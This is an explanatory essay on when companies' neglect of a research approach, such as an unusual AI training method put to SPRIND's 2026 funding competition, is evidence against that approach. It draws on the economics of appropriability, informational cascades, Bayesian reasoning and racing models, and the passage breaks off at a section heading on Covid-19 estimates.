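# When firms' neglect of a research approach is evidence against it

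## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A research approach is a distinct way of working on a problem, such as a type of model, a training method or a safety technique. Private companies decide where most research money goes. In the United States, they spent about $673 billion on R&D in 2022, while the federal government spent about $160 billion, according to the economist Clancy in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. So when companies that could pursue an approach don't, anyone else considering funding it has to ask why.

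One example is a funding competition for new kinds of AI that SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, opened in May 2026. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) asked for new model architectures and training methods, and ruled out incremental improvements to existing designs. Applicants had to offer at least a tenfold gain on some important measure, such as the data or energy a system needs. In July a jury of AI researchers, company founders and former staff of leading AI labs picked ten teams. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) describes their projects, which include systems that keep learning while in use, and foundation models (large general-purpose models) that learn from the weights of other neural networks instead of from text or images. Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Each team gets up to €3 million at first, and a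 team that passes both later reviews can receive €26.5 million.

Suppose a juror reads the proposal for a model trained on weights, searches everything the leading companies have published, and finds nothing like it. The juror could take this as a warning, because those companies employ many of the best researchers in the field, have far more computing power than any team in the competition, and would profit from a tenfold saving. Or the juror could take it as the reason for having a competition, since a public agency adds little by paying for work that Google would do anyway. SPRIND's rules favour unusual proposals, but the juror can't use them to judge which unusual proposals are good.

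### Four kinds of neglect

Neglect means little or no work on an approach by the firms able to pursue it. The juror has observed only an absence of papers and products, which could have arisen in four quite different ways.

Perhaps nobody at the companies considered the approach. Whole fields can overlook a useful method for decades. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of doing hard probability calculations by random sampling, in the early 1950s. Bayesian statisticians badly needed such a tool but adopted it widely only around 1990. If an oversight like that explains why the juror's search found nothing, the companies' silence doesn't reflect any judgement about the method.

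Someone at a firm may have considered the approach and rejected it. For example, a research manager may have read a two-page memo and assigned the staff to other work. In that case a competent person has judged the idea, but before any experiment and for reasons the juror does not know.

A company may also have tried the approach, got poor results and dropped it without publishing. Companies rarely report such failures, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two methods that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried and gave up while building a model that reasons step by step. One was the process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning and not just the final answer. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and follows up the better ones, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. DeepSeek added that the methods might still work despite its failures.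 Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) reported gains from building tree search into the training of a much smaller model, without a proportional increase in computing. The two results are compatible, since the models and the way of using the search differed. But they show that even a company's open report that it tried a method and stopped is weak evidence that the method cannot work.

Finally, a company may be working on the approach in secret, which looks the same as neglect from outside. The mathematician Andrew Wiles spent eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem without telling his colleagues, and released an old paper every six months so that they would not guess what he was doing. Anyone judging by his publications would have concluded that he was neglecting the problem.

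Akcigit and Liu (2013) argue in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that firms have reason to hide their failures as well as their successes, because a firm gains when its competitors waste time on a path it already knows to be a dead end. They write that pharmaceutical companies racing to develop the same drug typically try similar compounds and abandon them in turn, each unaware of what the others have found. In their model, this secrecy can also lead a firm to abandon a sound line of research because it has found nothing itself and sees no patent from its rival. An outsider who then treated both firms' absence as evidence against the research would be relying on one firm's guess about what the other had found.

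AI companies have become more guarded about their research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and now held back some strategically sensitive ones for six months. Work that might reveal a commercially valuable technique had become harder to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, and noted that some of this secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

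Secrets leak, mostly through people. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US National Research Council doubted that secrecy could ever be fully effective while technical staff change employers and rivals take products apart. Nolan reports data showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The companies therefore probably know much more about one another's abandoned projects than a public agency does. SPRIND narrows the gap somewhat by putting former lab staff on its jury, but their knowledge goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing it.

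### Private value, social value and appropriability

To judge whether firms' neglect of an approach is evidence against it, we need to know what the firms were trying to achieve, even if we already know exactly what happened inside each one. The private value of a result is the amount it earns or saves the firm that finds it. If a company discovers how to train its models on half the electricity and saves €10 million a year, the private value of that discovery is €10 million a year.

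Social value is what the result is worth to everyone, including the firm that discovers it. Suppose rivals learn the result within months and together save another €90 million a year by using it. The social value is then €100 million a year, ten times what the discoverer gets. Others can benefit this way partly because any number of people can use an idea without using it up. The National Research Council illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's remark that a man who lights his taper from another's "receives light without darkening me". It is also hard to use an idea while keeping it secret. A firm deciding what to study has no reason to count the €90 million. As Clancy puts it, the firm weighs the costs it bears against the benefits it expects to receive, not those that all firms will receive.

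Appropriability is the share of a result's social value that its discoverer can capture, so in the example it is 10%. It varies greatly between industries. A drug company can patent a molecule and charge for it for years, while competitors may learn a training trick from a conversation; the National Research Council noted that patents matter greatly in pharmaceuticals and much less in computing. The share seems to be very small for the American economy as a whole. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation over the postwar period. Because that figure averages over decades and very different industries, it is weak evidence about any particular AI method. Research can also be profitable when the share is low, since 2% of an enormous gain can repay its cost many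 times over.

A company may also earn far more from a minor product feature than the feature is worth to society, because the feature takes customers from a rival. The National Research Council calls this business stealing. The amount of commercial research on an approach therefore doesn't prove that its social value is high or low.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are in, which research is worth doing. Two chemists might be equally good at lab work and have the same list of thirty ideas, with enough money to pursue three each. If one picks ideas that work out year after year and the other does not, the first has better research taste.

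Researchers who have tried to measure taste define it slightly differently. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes designing experiments and interpreting their results, and measures only these parts. It compared how much computing time human experts and AI models needed to reach a given score on the same fixed research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. But the test starts after somebody has chosen the problem, and SPRIND's juror is still struggling with that choice.

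A study by Zhong and colleagues is more relevant to the juror's difficulty. They had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature published up to the end of 2025, and compared these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts then reviewed a selection without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, and Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. This gives modest support for being suspicious of a direction nobody is pursuing. The support is limited because the unusual ideas all came from language models, which had trouble turning a reasonable direction into a concrete plan. An unusual proposal from an experienced human team might do better. The experts may also share the blind spots of the field whose choices they were, in effect,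 checking.

People's taste in research is also far from perfect. Clancy, drawing on studies of peer review, describes the relation between reviewers' scores and the later impact of research as positive but very noisy. A company's decision to reject an approach is only as informative as the taste of the people who made it, and a funder who overrules that decision is relying on its own imperfect taste.

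### Two meanings of "unpromising"

People who say that companies ignore an approach because it is unpromising may mean that it is unlikely to work or that it is unlikely to be profitable. Much of the dispute depends on this difference, and people can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing.

Suppose two approaches would each cost a firm €20 million to investigate, and each would be worth €1 billion to society if it succeeded. One is a training method that has a fair chance of working but that rivals could copy from a single paper. The other is unlikely to work, but the firm could patent it.

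| | Easily copied method | Patentable long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 30% | 1% |
| Share of the social value that the firm captures | 2% | 50% |
| Firm's average return | €6 million | €5 million |
| Society's average return | €300 million | €10 million |

The average return is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. If the easily copied method succeeded, the firm would capture €20 million of the €1 billion, so a 30% chance of success gives it an average return of €6 million. A firm that counts only its own returns will turn down both approaches, since neither is likely to earn back the €20 million. The two refusals look the same from outside, but society would on average get back fifteen times the cost of the easily copied method and only half the cost of the long shot.

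For a public agency or a charity, how promising an approach is depends on how likely it is to work and how much society would benefit if it did. The easily copied method is very promising in this sense, even though it would earn a firm little, so a researcher who calls it unpromising is wrong.

### Three positions and the questions that divide them

The first position is efficient neglect, the claim that firms ignore an approach because it probably would not work or would be worth little if it did. Firms have money, skilled staff and strong reasons to find good approaches before their rivals do. On this view, the juror should think less of the proposal after learning that no firm works on it.

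Others hold that companies pass over good research whenever it would not be profitable, for instance because the results would be too easy to copy or would arrive too late for the firm to use. On this view, neglect mainly reflects what is profitable, so it is weak evidence against a research approach.

Supporters of the third position doubt that non-market funders (government agencies, charities and philanthropists who pay for research without seeking profit from it) can tell good neglected approaches from bad ones. Even if firms leave valuable work undone, these funders might make worse choices than firms do.

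A person can consistently hold the second and third of these views together, believing that markets miss good research and that governments would miss it too. Which combination is right depends on four questions of fact:

1. Do firms outside AI, in fields such as medicine, defence and energy, pass over good research?
2. Do AI companies do so, given how much money they have and how hard they compete?
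3. Is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, a special case, or do companies have the same reasons to pursue it as any other AI research?
4. When non-market funders back approaches that firms have left alone, do they choose better than the firms did?

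## The case that neglect signals a bad idea

The efficient-neglect argument starts from firms' incentives. A company that learned to train its models on a tenth of the data would save a great deal of money and might overtake its rivals, so companies pay skilled people to look for such methods. If an approach were good, one of these people would probably notice it, and their company could afford to try it and would have good reason to continue if early results were encouraging.

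The argument holds even if individual companies often misjudge ideas, because a researcher whose good idea is turned down can take it to a rival, or find an investor and start a new company. A good approach stays neglected only if every firm and every investor misses it. So when many capable firms have had years to take up an approach and none has, the most likely explanation is that it has some flaw, even if an outsider can't see it. Some people apply the same reasoning to timing, and claim that firms would be spending more if advanced AI were near.

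The computational linguist Li applied this reasoning to academic research in a July 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. Li began with the efficient market hypothesis, which roughly holds that nobody can beat a financial market by trading cleverly. In an old joke about it, an economist walks past a $20 bill on the ground, reasoning that if it were real, someone would already have picked it up. Li thinks such bills exist but don't stay there for long. If share prices fell whenever New York was cloudy, the first trader to notice would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. Li likened a solvable open problem to one of these bills, which a researcher picks up by publishing the solution.

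Li's main example is BERT, a language model released in 2018 that beat earlier systems on the standard tests of language processing. Researchers rushed to apply it to every important problem in the field, and by mid-2019 they had finished the straightforward applications. Similarly, Uber launched in 2009 and Instagram in 2010, soon after people began carrying phones with internet connections, GPS and decent cameras.

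Li drew a rule of thumb from this. If an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years or more, it probably isn't a real opportunity. An idea has better prospects if the tools are only a few months old, if it needs data or resources that nobody else has, or if it needs an unusual combination of insights.

The rule applies more strongly to outsiders than to experts. According to Li, a newcomer who believes that everyone in a field has missed something is almost certainly wrong, but a specialist in an area that only a handful of people understand will sometimes see a real opportunity before the others take it. A juror in the SPRIND competition could be in either position, since a researcher who has spent ten years on language models may be new to models that learn from the weights of other networks.

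Li's examples are all opportunities that somebody took. We can't list the uses of BERT that nobody has thought of, so we can't estimate from these examples how many opportunities are still being missed.

### Good ideas that experts left alone

The statistician Radford Neal replied to Li with cases from his own research. One was Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random-sampling method that Bayesian statisticians took up decades after physicists invented it. Statisticians had many chances to hear of it sooner, since a leading statistics journal published a general form in 1970 and some engineers and computer scientists, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, used it in the early 1980s. Neal doesn't think anyone considered it for Bayesian problems and rejected it. He thinks nobody knew both what the physicists' methods could do and which calculations were holding the statisticians back.

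Statisticians were also slow to adopt a faster version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Physicists invented it in 1987, and Neal began using it for Bayesian neural networks in 1992. He showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods, gave talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis. Few other statisticians used it until after he wrote a review of it in 2010, and it is now common in statistical software. A statistician who followed the three-year rule in 2005 would have dismissed it.

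Neal's other case concerns error-correcting codes, which add extra data to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes in 1963, but for many years textbooks stated that practical codes were unlikely ever to come close to Shannon's limit. In 1996 David MacKay and Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes comes very close to it. Turbo codes, a different family, had done so a few years earlier. Neal blames the neglect on tunnel vision: researchers assumed that no code could do much better than the ones they were already studying, and they could always publish another paper on a variation of those.

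Li conceded that the rule fits incremental research better than groundbreaking ideas. Li gave deep learning as a counterexample, since it could probably have taken off sooner. The tools existed, but few people before 2010 expected neural networks to work. Li still thought the rule held for ordinary research, arguing that if a typical paper at the main language-processing conferences had never appeared, someone else would almost certainly have published something very similar within a year or two. Li's concession matters for SPRIND's juror because the competition excludes incremental improvements and so asks for the kind of idea the rule fits least.

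Neal's cases show that a whole field of able people can miss a valuable method for decades without anyone having found a fault in it. They don't show that companies overlook profitable research, because they concern academics, who compete for publications and posts. A statistician who ignored a method a thousand times faster than the usual one lost no customers by doing so. The cases also don't show how often this kind of neglect happens, since Neal picked ones he knew had ended well, and nobody has counted the old ideas that were rightly left unused.

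### What has to be true of the firms

Firms' neglect of an approach is strong evidence against it only if they know about it, can pursue it, expect to profit if it succeeds, and judge it independently of one another.

If the firms have never thought of an approach, their neglect is no evidence about its merits. Li's three-year rule partly tests whether they have, since somebody has probably thought of an obvious idea that people could have tried for years. But nobody may have thought of an idea that combines two distant fields, as with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

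A firm that knows of an approach may still lack the means to try it. Some training methods might show their benefits only in very large models, which a start-up with €2 million can't afford to train. The start-up's failure to use such a method is therefore no evidence against it. If only four companies have enough computing power to test the method, the industry's neglect of it reflects at most four judgements, however many AI companies there are.

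Firms also need to expect a profit. Another commenter on Li's post complained that nobody seemed to have published the protein composition of fascial fluid, the liquid in the body's connective tissue. Any suitable laboratory could measure it, but few people care about the answer. In reply, Li narrowed the claim from "most solvable problems" to the important ones. A company considers a problem important if it affects profits, so the argument covers only research that firms would expect to be profitable.

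The argument relies on how many firms rejected the approach, so it matters whether they decided independently. Five refusals are much stronger evidence than one if five teams each studied the approach and disliked it, but if four of the companies followed the fifth, the five refusals reflect only one team's judgment.

When one of these conditions fails, neglect is weaker evidence against the approach, but it isn't evidence for it. The juror's estimate should stay close to where it was before. Most ideas are bad, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

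### When nobody can profit but good work remains

Suppose that all four conditions hold except the one about profit. Firms know about an approach and could pursue it, but each has concluded that it wouldn't earn back its cost. The approach could still be worth pursuing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, made a distinction in 2017 that explains why.

Yudkowsky calls a market efficient if you can't predict how its prices will move on average. This depends on who is predicting. A share price may be efficient relative to an ordinary investor but not relative to a company insider. He calls a market inexploitable if people like you can't make money from its mistakes, even when you can see them. His example is a town where many buyers believe house prices can only rise. A hedge fund manager may be sure the houses are overpriced but has no way to bet against a particular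 house, so the manager can't profit and the prices stay too high.

Adequacy concerns how well a system produces something other than money. For example, a system is adequate at saving lives for $10 each if no obvious opportunities to save a life at that price remain. To ask whether a system is adequate, we have to specify the input and the desired output, such as dollars and lives.

In the earlier example, no firm can raise its profits by taking up the easily copied training method, so the firms have missed no chance to make money. But they are inadequate at turning research spending into benefits for society, because they neglect a project whose benefits would on average be worth fifteen times its cost.

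Yudkowsky also described how neglect can persist even when some people want to fix it. In his simplified model of academia, researchers take any project that brings enough citations, and grantmakers fund any project that improves health cheaply enough. A project that would improve health very cheaply but attract few citations goes undone. One researcher who cares more about health than citations can solve the problem, because the grantmakers are eager to pay. But if the grantmakers want prestige instead, that researcher can't get funding, and a lone grantmaker who cares about health can't find a qualified researcher. An agency with money to spend on a neglected approach may therefore find nobody qualified to do the work.

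The housing example also gives some support to efficient neglect. Buyers can't bet against an overpriced house, but anyone with the money can buy an underpriced one, so overpriced houses stay on the market and bargains sell quickly. Research firms are similar. When Color Labs, a photo-sharing start-up, raised $41 million, many onlookers correctly predicted that it would fail, but they had no way to profit from their prediction. The team eventually sold itself to Apple for $7 million. A bad approach can therefore attract money for a long time, whereas anyone with the means can pursue a good and profitable one that nobody is working on. For research that would pay, neglect is probably better evidence that an approach is bad than popularity is that an approach is good.

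Yudkowsky warned against using the idea of inadequacy too freely. Almost anyone can think of a reason why some institution is failing, but one such reason doesn't show that the institution has missed easy gains.

### How far neglect should move an estimate

Call an approach promising if it would be worth more to society than it costs. Imagine 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are promising, so the juror gives each one a 10% chance of being promising before learning anything about firms. Suppose that firms neglect 20% of the promising proposals and 95% of the unpromising ones. They then neglect 20 promising proposals and 855 unpromising ones. If the juror learns that firms neglect a particular proposal, the chance that it is promising falls to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

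By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a claim after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21, so the starting odds of 1 to 9 shrink to about a fifth of their size.

Now suppose success would not be profitable, so firms neglect even promising approaches 90% of the time. They neglect 90 promising proposals and the same 855 unpromising ones, and the estimate falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so the juror has learned almost nothing from the neglect.

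So the result depends mostly on the 20%, and it is easy to be too confident about that figure. Suppose that a firm takes up a promising approach exactly when it knows of it, can pursue it and expects to profit. If each of these is true 93% of the time, independently of the others, the firm takes up about 80% of promising approaches, as in the first calculation. If each is true 80% of the time, the firm still sounds capable, but it takes up only about 51%. Neglect then lowers the estimate to 5.4%, more than twice the earlier figure.

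Nobody has measured these percentages for AI research, so the calculation can't give the juror an answer, but it shows which quantities to argue about. It also requires a starting estimate that doesn't already account for neglect. SPRIND asked for departures from existing designs, so a juror who says that one in ten of its applicants has a promising idea may already have accounted for the companies' lack of interest. Lowering the 10% for neglect would then count the same evidence twice.

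The juror sees only whether firms publish, so secret work looks like neglect. Suppose firms conceal half of the approaches they are working on. Of the 100 promising proposals, they neglect 20 and work in secret on 40. Of the 900 unpromising ones, they neglect 855 and work in secret on 22 or 23. A proposal on which firms have published nothing then has a 6.4% chance of being promising, compared with 2.3% if firms concealed nothing. But in two-thirds of the promising cases a firm is already doing the work, so the chance that such a proposal is both promising and neglected is only about 2.1%. Allowing for secrecy should therefore make the juror more confident that the idea is good, but not that public money would add much.

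### When firms copy one another

So far the calculation has treated firms as a single group. Suppose instead that there are five firms, each of which neglects a promising approach half the time and an unpromising one 95% of the time. Neglect by one firm is weak evidence against an approach, but neglect by all five can be strong evidence, depending on how many of them decided independently.

| How the five firms decide | Chance that all five neglect a promising approach | Chance that all five neglect an unpromising approach | Estimate after seeing that all five neglect it (10% before) |
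|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 3% | 77% | 0.4% |
| Two decide independently and the other three copy them | 25% | 90% | 3.0% |
| One decides and the other four copy it | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |

The three cases look the same from outside because five companies have passed over the approach in each. But the estimate is more than twelve times as large when four firms copy a leader as when all five decide alone.

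Even sensible firms can copy one another. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows how rational people who learn from others' choices can end up ignoring most of what they collectively know. In its example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the first person's tip was. It cancels her own, so she goes by the starting odds and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true for each person after that, so everyone eats at A, although the tips taken together make it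 practically certain that B is better.

Banerjee mentions academics who choose "hot" topics as another instance of people following one another, and his full model resembles the search for a good research approach more closely. There are a great many options and only one is right. Each person has a tip with probability α, and a tip is correct with probability β. The chance that nobody ever picks the right option is at least as large as

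(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)),

however many people take part. If half of them have tips and 30% of the tips are correct, this comes to about 54%. Had they chosen without watching one another, each would have had a 15% chance of picking the right option, and among 100 people somebody almost certainly would have.

In the same year, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to do what earlier people did, regardless of their own information. One of their examples is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that another journal rejected the paper will lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections will lean further. Since the process ends as soon as a journal accepts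 the paper, only a cascade of rejections can form. A researcher who takes a proposal from one company to the next could be rejected in the same way.

Their basic model can be applied to firms. An approach is equally likely to be good or bad. Firms decide in turn whether to adopt it, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Each also runs a private test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. Suppose the approach is good but the first firm's test is misleading, so the firm declines. If the second firm's test is unfavourable, it also declines. If the test is favourable, the two results cancel out and the firm tosses a coin. Once both firms have declined, the third should decline even if its own test was favourable, because the first firm must have had an unfavourable result and the second probably did too. Later firms therefore learn nothing about the third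 firm's test from its refusal, and each of them is in the same position as the third.

If each firm's own test is right 75% of the time, a long line of firms ends up in the right cascade about 81% of the time, as Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated. A thousand firms are therefore only slightly more reliable than one, and they end up rejecting a good approach about 19% of the time.

The order in which firms decide also matters. If the best-informed firm goes first, the second firm defers to it, and nobody learns from the second firm's test. Later firms would be better off if the leader's judgement were slightly worse than theirs, because the second firm would then rely on its own. In an industry where everyone watches one leading laboratory, other companies' refusals to pursue an approach may add very little evidence against it beyond the leader's refusal.

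A reward for being first works against herding. Banerjee extended his model so that the first person to choose the right option earned more than those who followed. People then relied on their own information for longer, and a large enough first prize could remove herding altogether. He doubted that prizes are usually that large, because patent protection varies a great deal. High appropriability gives firms more reason both to pursue a good approach and to form their own opinion of it, although a large first prize can also lead them to race.

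Copying doesn't always destroy information. Banerjee pointed out that if people can adjust their choices finely enough, each choice reveals what the person knew, and later people can use it. A company that saw a rival spend €7 million on an approach and then cut the budget to €1 million would learn more than if it knew only whether the rival was still interested. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues review three decades of later work in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and find that learning from others can pool information efficiently, lead to inaccurate decisions or stop altogether.

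In these models, copying can make refusals nearly worthless as evidence, but the models don't measure how much AI companies copy one another. A juror whose colleagues include former lab staff could ask them whether each company ran its own experiment and whether the companies stopped for different reasons. A different problem at each of five companies would be much stronger evidence against the approach than the same second-hand explanation from all five.

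### What a cheap test and the next euro are worth

An approach can be worth funding even when the estimated chance that it is promising is low. Suppose an approach costs €20 million whether or not it is promising, and yields €1 billion on average if it is and nothing if it isn't. Funding is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is promising exceeds 2%. An estimate of 2.3% barely justifies funding, 5.5% easily does, and the 0.4% that results from five independent refusals does not.

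A funder who can run a cheap trial first can accept a lower chance of success. Yudkowsky's wife, for example, had seasonal depression, for which the standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. He wondered whether far more light would work better, searched for anyone who had tried it and found nobody. He treated the lack of earlier attempts as only a weak reason for doubt and hung more than a hundred LED bulbs in their flat. He reported that the bulbs seemed to have mostly cured her, and that they cost less than sending her to Chile for four months. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence about the treatment, but a modest chance of success was enough to justify buying the bulbs.

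Trials are especially useful if firms have been copying one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a public result can break a cascade even after thousands of firms have joined, and even if the result is less informative than a single firm's private test, because the cascade rests on the information of its first few members. In their example with tests that are 75% accurate, about ten public results over the course of 1,000 decisions raised the chance of ending up in the right cascade from 81% to 98%. Hybrid corn is a possible real case. Iowa farmers took an average of nine years to adopt it after first hearing of it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues think new evidence of its effectiveness probably set off its later spread. A small public experiment on a neglected approach could similarly lead several companies to look at it again.

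Neglect can also raise the value of the next euro, because the easiest progress has not yet been made. Suppose each doubling of total spending on an approach brings the same additional benefit. The next euro then does 100 times as much good for an approach that has received €1 million as for an equally promising one that has received €100 million. This assumption fails if an approach needs a large sum before it produces anything, for example because the first useful result requires training a very large model.

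The funder then has to weigh the larger gain from the next euro spent on a neglected approach against the lower chance that the approach is promising. In the first calculation, firms took up 80 of the 100 promising approaches and 45 of the 900 unpromising ones, so an approach they pursued had a 64% chance of being promising, against 2.3% for one they neglected. For the neglected approach to be the better choice, the next euro would have to do about 28 times as much good on a promising neglected approach as on a promising pursued one. If success would not be profitable, the chances are 18% and 9.5%, and the next euro would have to do only about twice as much good.

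## The case that firms neglect good research because it does not pay them

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies would do too little basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular use in mind. Its results are often useful in several fields, and a firm that works in only one of them gains nothing from the others. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes one of his examples. Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no practical aim because it expected to benefit from almost any breakthrough in that new field. The work led to nylon. A company with a single product would have had much less reason to pay for it.

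Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He explained that a firm that discovers something useful can try to sell the information, but buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only partly. Suppose one inventor finds that a certain metal withstands high heat, and this leads another to test related metals. The second inventor has used the first one's discovery, but a patent law that made every such user pay would be impossibly complicated. Research is also risky, and a firm can't insure itself against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed.

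The chance to take business from rivals, or to win a race that others would have won almost as soon, pushes firms to do too much research. Bryan and Williams, in *Innovation* (2021), conclude that theory alone can't settle whether these incentives outweigh the ones that lead firms to do too little. The studies they review find that research is worth much more to society than to the firms that pay for it. One estimates that the social return is at least twice the private return. That would leave firms with up to half the gain, far more than the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated, so economists agree much more on whether firms do too little research than on how large the shortfall is.

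### From how much research to which research

SPRIND's juror wouldn't learn much from a general shortage of research. Suppose firms captured 10% of the value of every approach, and every approach cost the same to investigate. Firms would do too little research, but they would still choose the best approaches and drop the weakest. For the neglected approaches to include good ones, something has to discourage firms from pursuing particular kinds of approach.

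Arrow identified several such biases, the strongest of them against basic research. Its only product is information for other researchers, and a firm can profit from that only by keeping others from using it. He also suggested, more tentatively, that firms have too little reason to attempt major inventions. Suppose a product costs €10 to make and sells for €10. An inventor who cuts the cost to €9 can charge manufacturers a royalty of €1 and collect the whole saving. If the invention instead cuts the cost to €2, the inventor might earn most by letting the price fall to €7, which brings in more customers. The inventor can't charge those customers for the part of the benefit they receive.

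A firm's existing profits also weaken its incentive to develop a product that would replace them. Suppose a company earns €100 million a year from a product no one else can sell, and a new product would replace it and earn €130 million. The company would gain only €30 million a year by developing the new product, while a newcomer with no existing profits to lose would gain the full €130 million. If the research cost the equivalent of €50 million a year, only the newcomer would do it.

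Akcigit and colleagues used data on French companies from 2000 to 2006 to try to measure how far firms' choices depart from the best mix of basic and applied research. In their model, firms fail to take into account 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others. A planner would move money from applied research, which firms overdo, to basic research, without spending a much larger share of the economy's resources on research overall. A subsidy at one rate for all research would therefore worsen the excess of applied research. The best policy in the model covers 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research.

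In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu adds two other reasons firms may develop the wrong technologies. Some products sell at a larger margin over cost than others, and some affect people who neither make nor buy them. In all these accounts, the discoverer fails to capture the full value of a good approach or loses something by finding it, but firms can choose badly even when the discoverer captures all the value.

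### A race between a vaccine and a drug

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) considers a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it arrives first, but only 5 if the drug already exists, because then only people at high risk will get vaccinated. The drug is worth 6 if it comes first and 3 if it follows the vaccine, since fewer people will need treatment. Together they are therefore worth 13 to society if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. In this model the firm that makes a discovery receives its full social value, so copying does not reduce the firm's reward.

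Suppose a single firm working on the vaccine discovers it at a rate of λA = 0.1 a year, and a single firm working on the drug discovers it at a rate of λB = 0.3 a year. A lone firm then needs ten years on average to find the vaccine and a little over three to find the drug. Later results count for less, at a discount rate of 0.05 a year. The discovery rates are only illustrative.

A firm with no rivals does best by starting with the vaccine, which gives it an average payoff of 8.4 after discounting, compared with 8.0 for the drug. When there are two firms, each chooses where to start, and after the first discovery both work on whatever remains. The table shows a firm's own average payoff in this case.

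| | Rival starts with the vaccine | Rival starts with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Firm starts with the vaccine | 5.11 | 3.86 |
| Firm starts with the drug | 5.64 | 4.62 |

Each firm earns more by starting with the drug, whatever its rival does. Both therefore start with the drug and get 4.62 each, although each would have got 5.11 if both had started with the vaccine. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Society also loses, because the combined payoff falls from 10.2 to 9.2.

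Bryan and colleagues express the general result as two conditions. Write N for the number of firms and r for the discount rate. PA is what society gains when the vaccine arrives first, including the discounted value of the drug to come, and PB is the same for the drug. It is best for society that every firm starts with the vaccine if

λA PA ≥ λB PB − [N(λB − λA) / (r + NλA)] λA PA.

With two firms in the example, the left side is 1.28 and the right side 0.96, so the vaccine should come first. But "everyone on the vaccine" is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by departing from it alone, only if the left side is still the larger after we add a racing term to the right:

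(N − 1)(λBπB − λAπA).

Here πA = 10 and πB = 6 are the values of the vaccine and the drug when each comes first. Multiplying each value by the project's speed gives the value a firm can expect to win per year of work, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for the vaccine and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the drug. The racing term is zero with one firm, 0.8 with two and 8 with eleven. With two firms, it raises the right side to 1.76, and the condition fails.

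Racing here means choosing a quicker, less valuable project because a rival might finish first. A firm that switches to the drug makes its rival less likely to find the vaccine while the vaccine is still worth 10. The firm ignores this loss because the rival bears it.

Both firms meet all four conditions that were supposed to make neglect strong evidence against an approach, and neither starts with the vaccine. A juror therefore also has to check whether firms have a quicker substitute that pays them better.

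Racing may also make the neglect of a slow approach weaker evidence against it when many firms compete for large rewards than when few firms compete for small ones. Larger rewards attract more firms, and each additional firm increases the racing term. Bryan and colleagues prove that when payoffs are high enough, it is never an equilibrium for every firm to work on the vaccine.

The damage in the example is limited to a delay, though. Once one firm has found the drug, which takes less than two years on average, both turn to the better project, the vaccine. They would abandon the vaccine if some other use of their staff paid more than the 5 it is now worth.

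### What the Covid-19 estimates show

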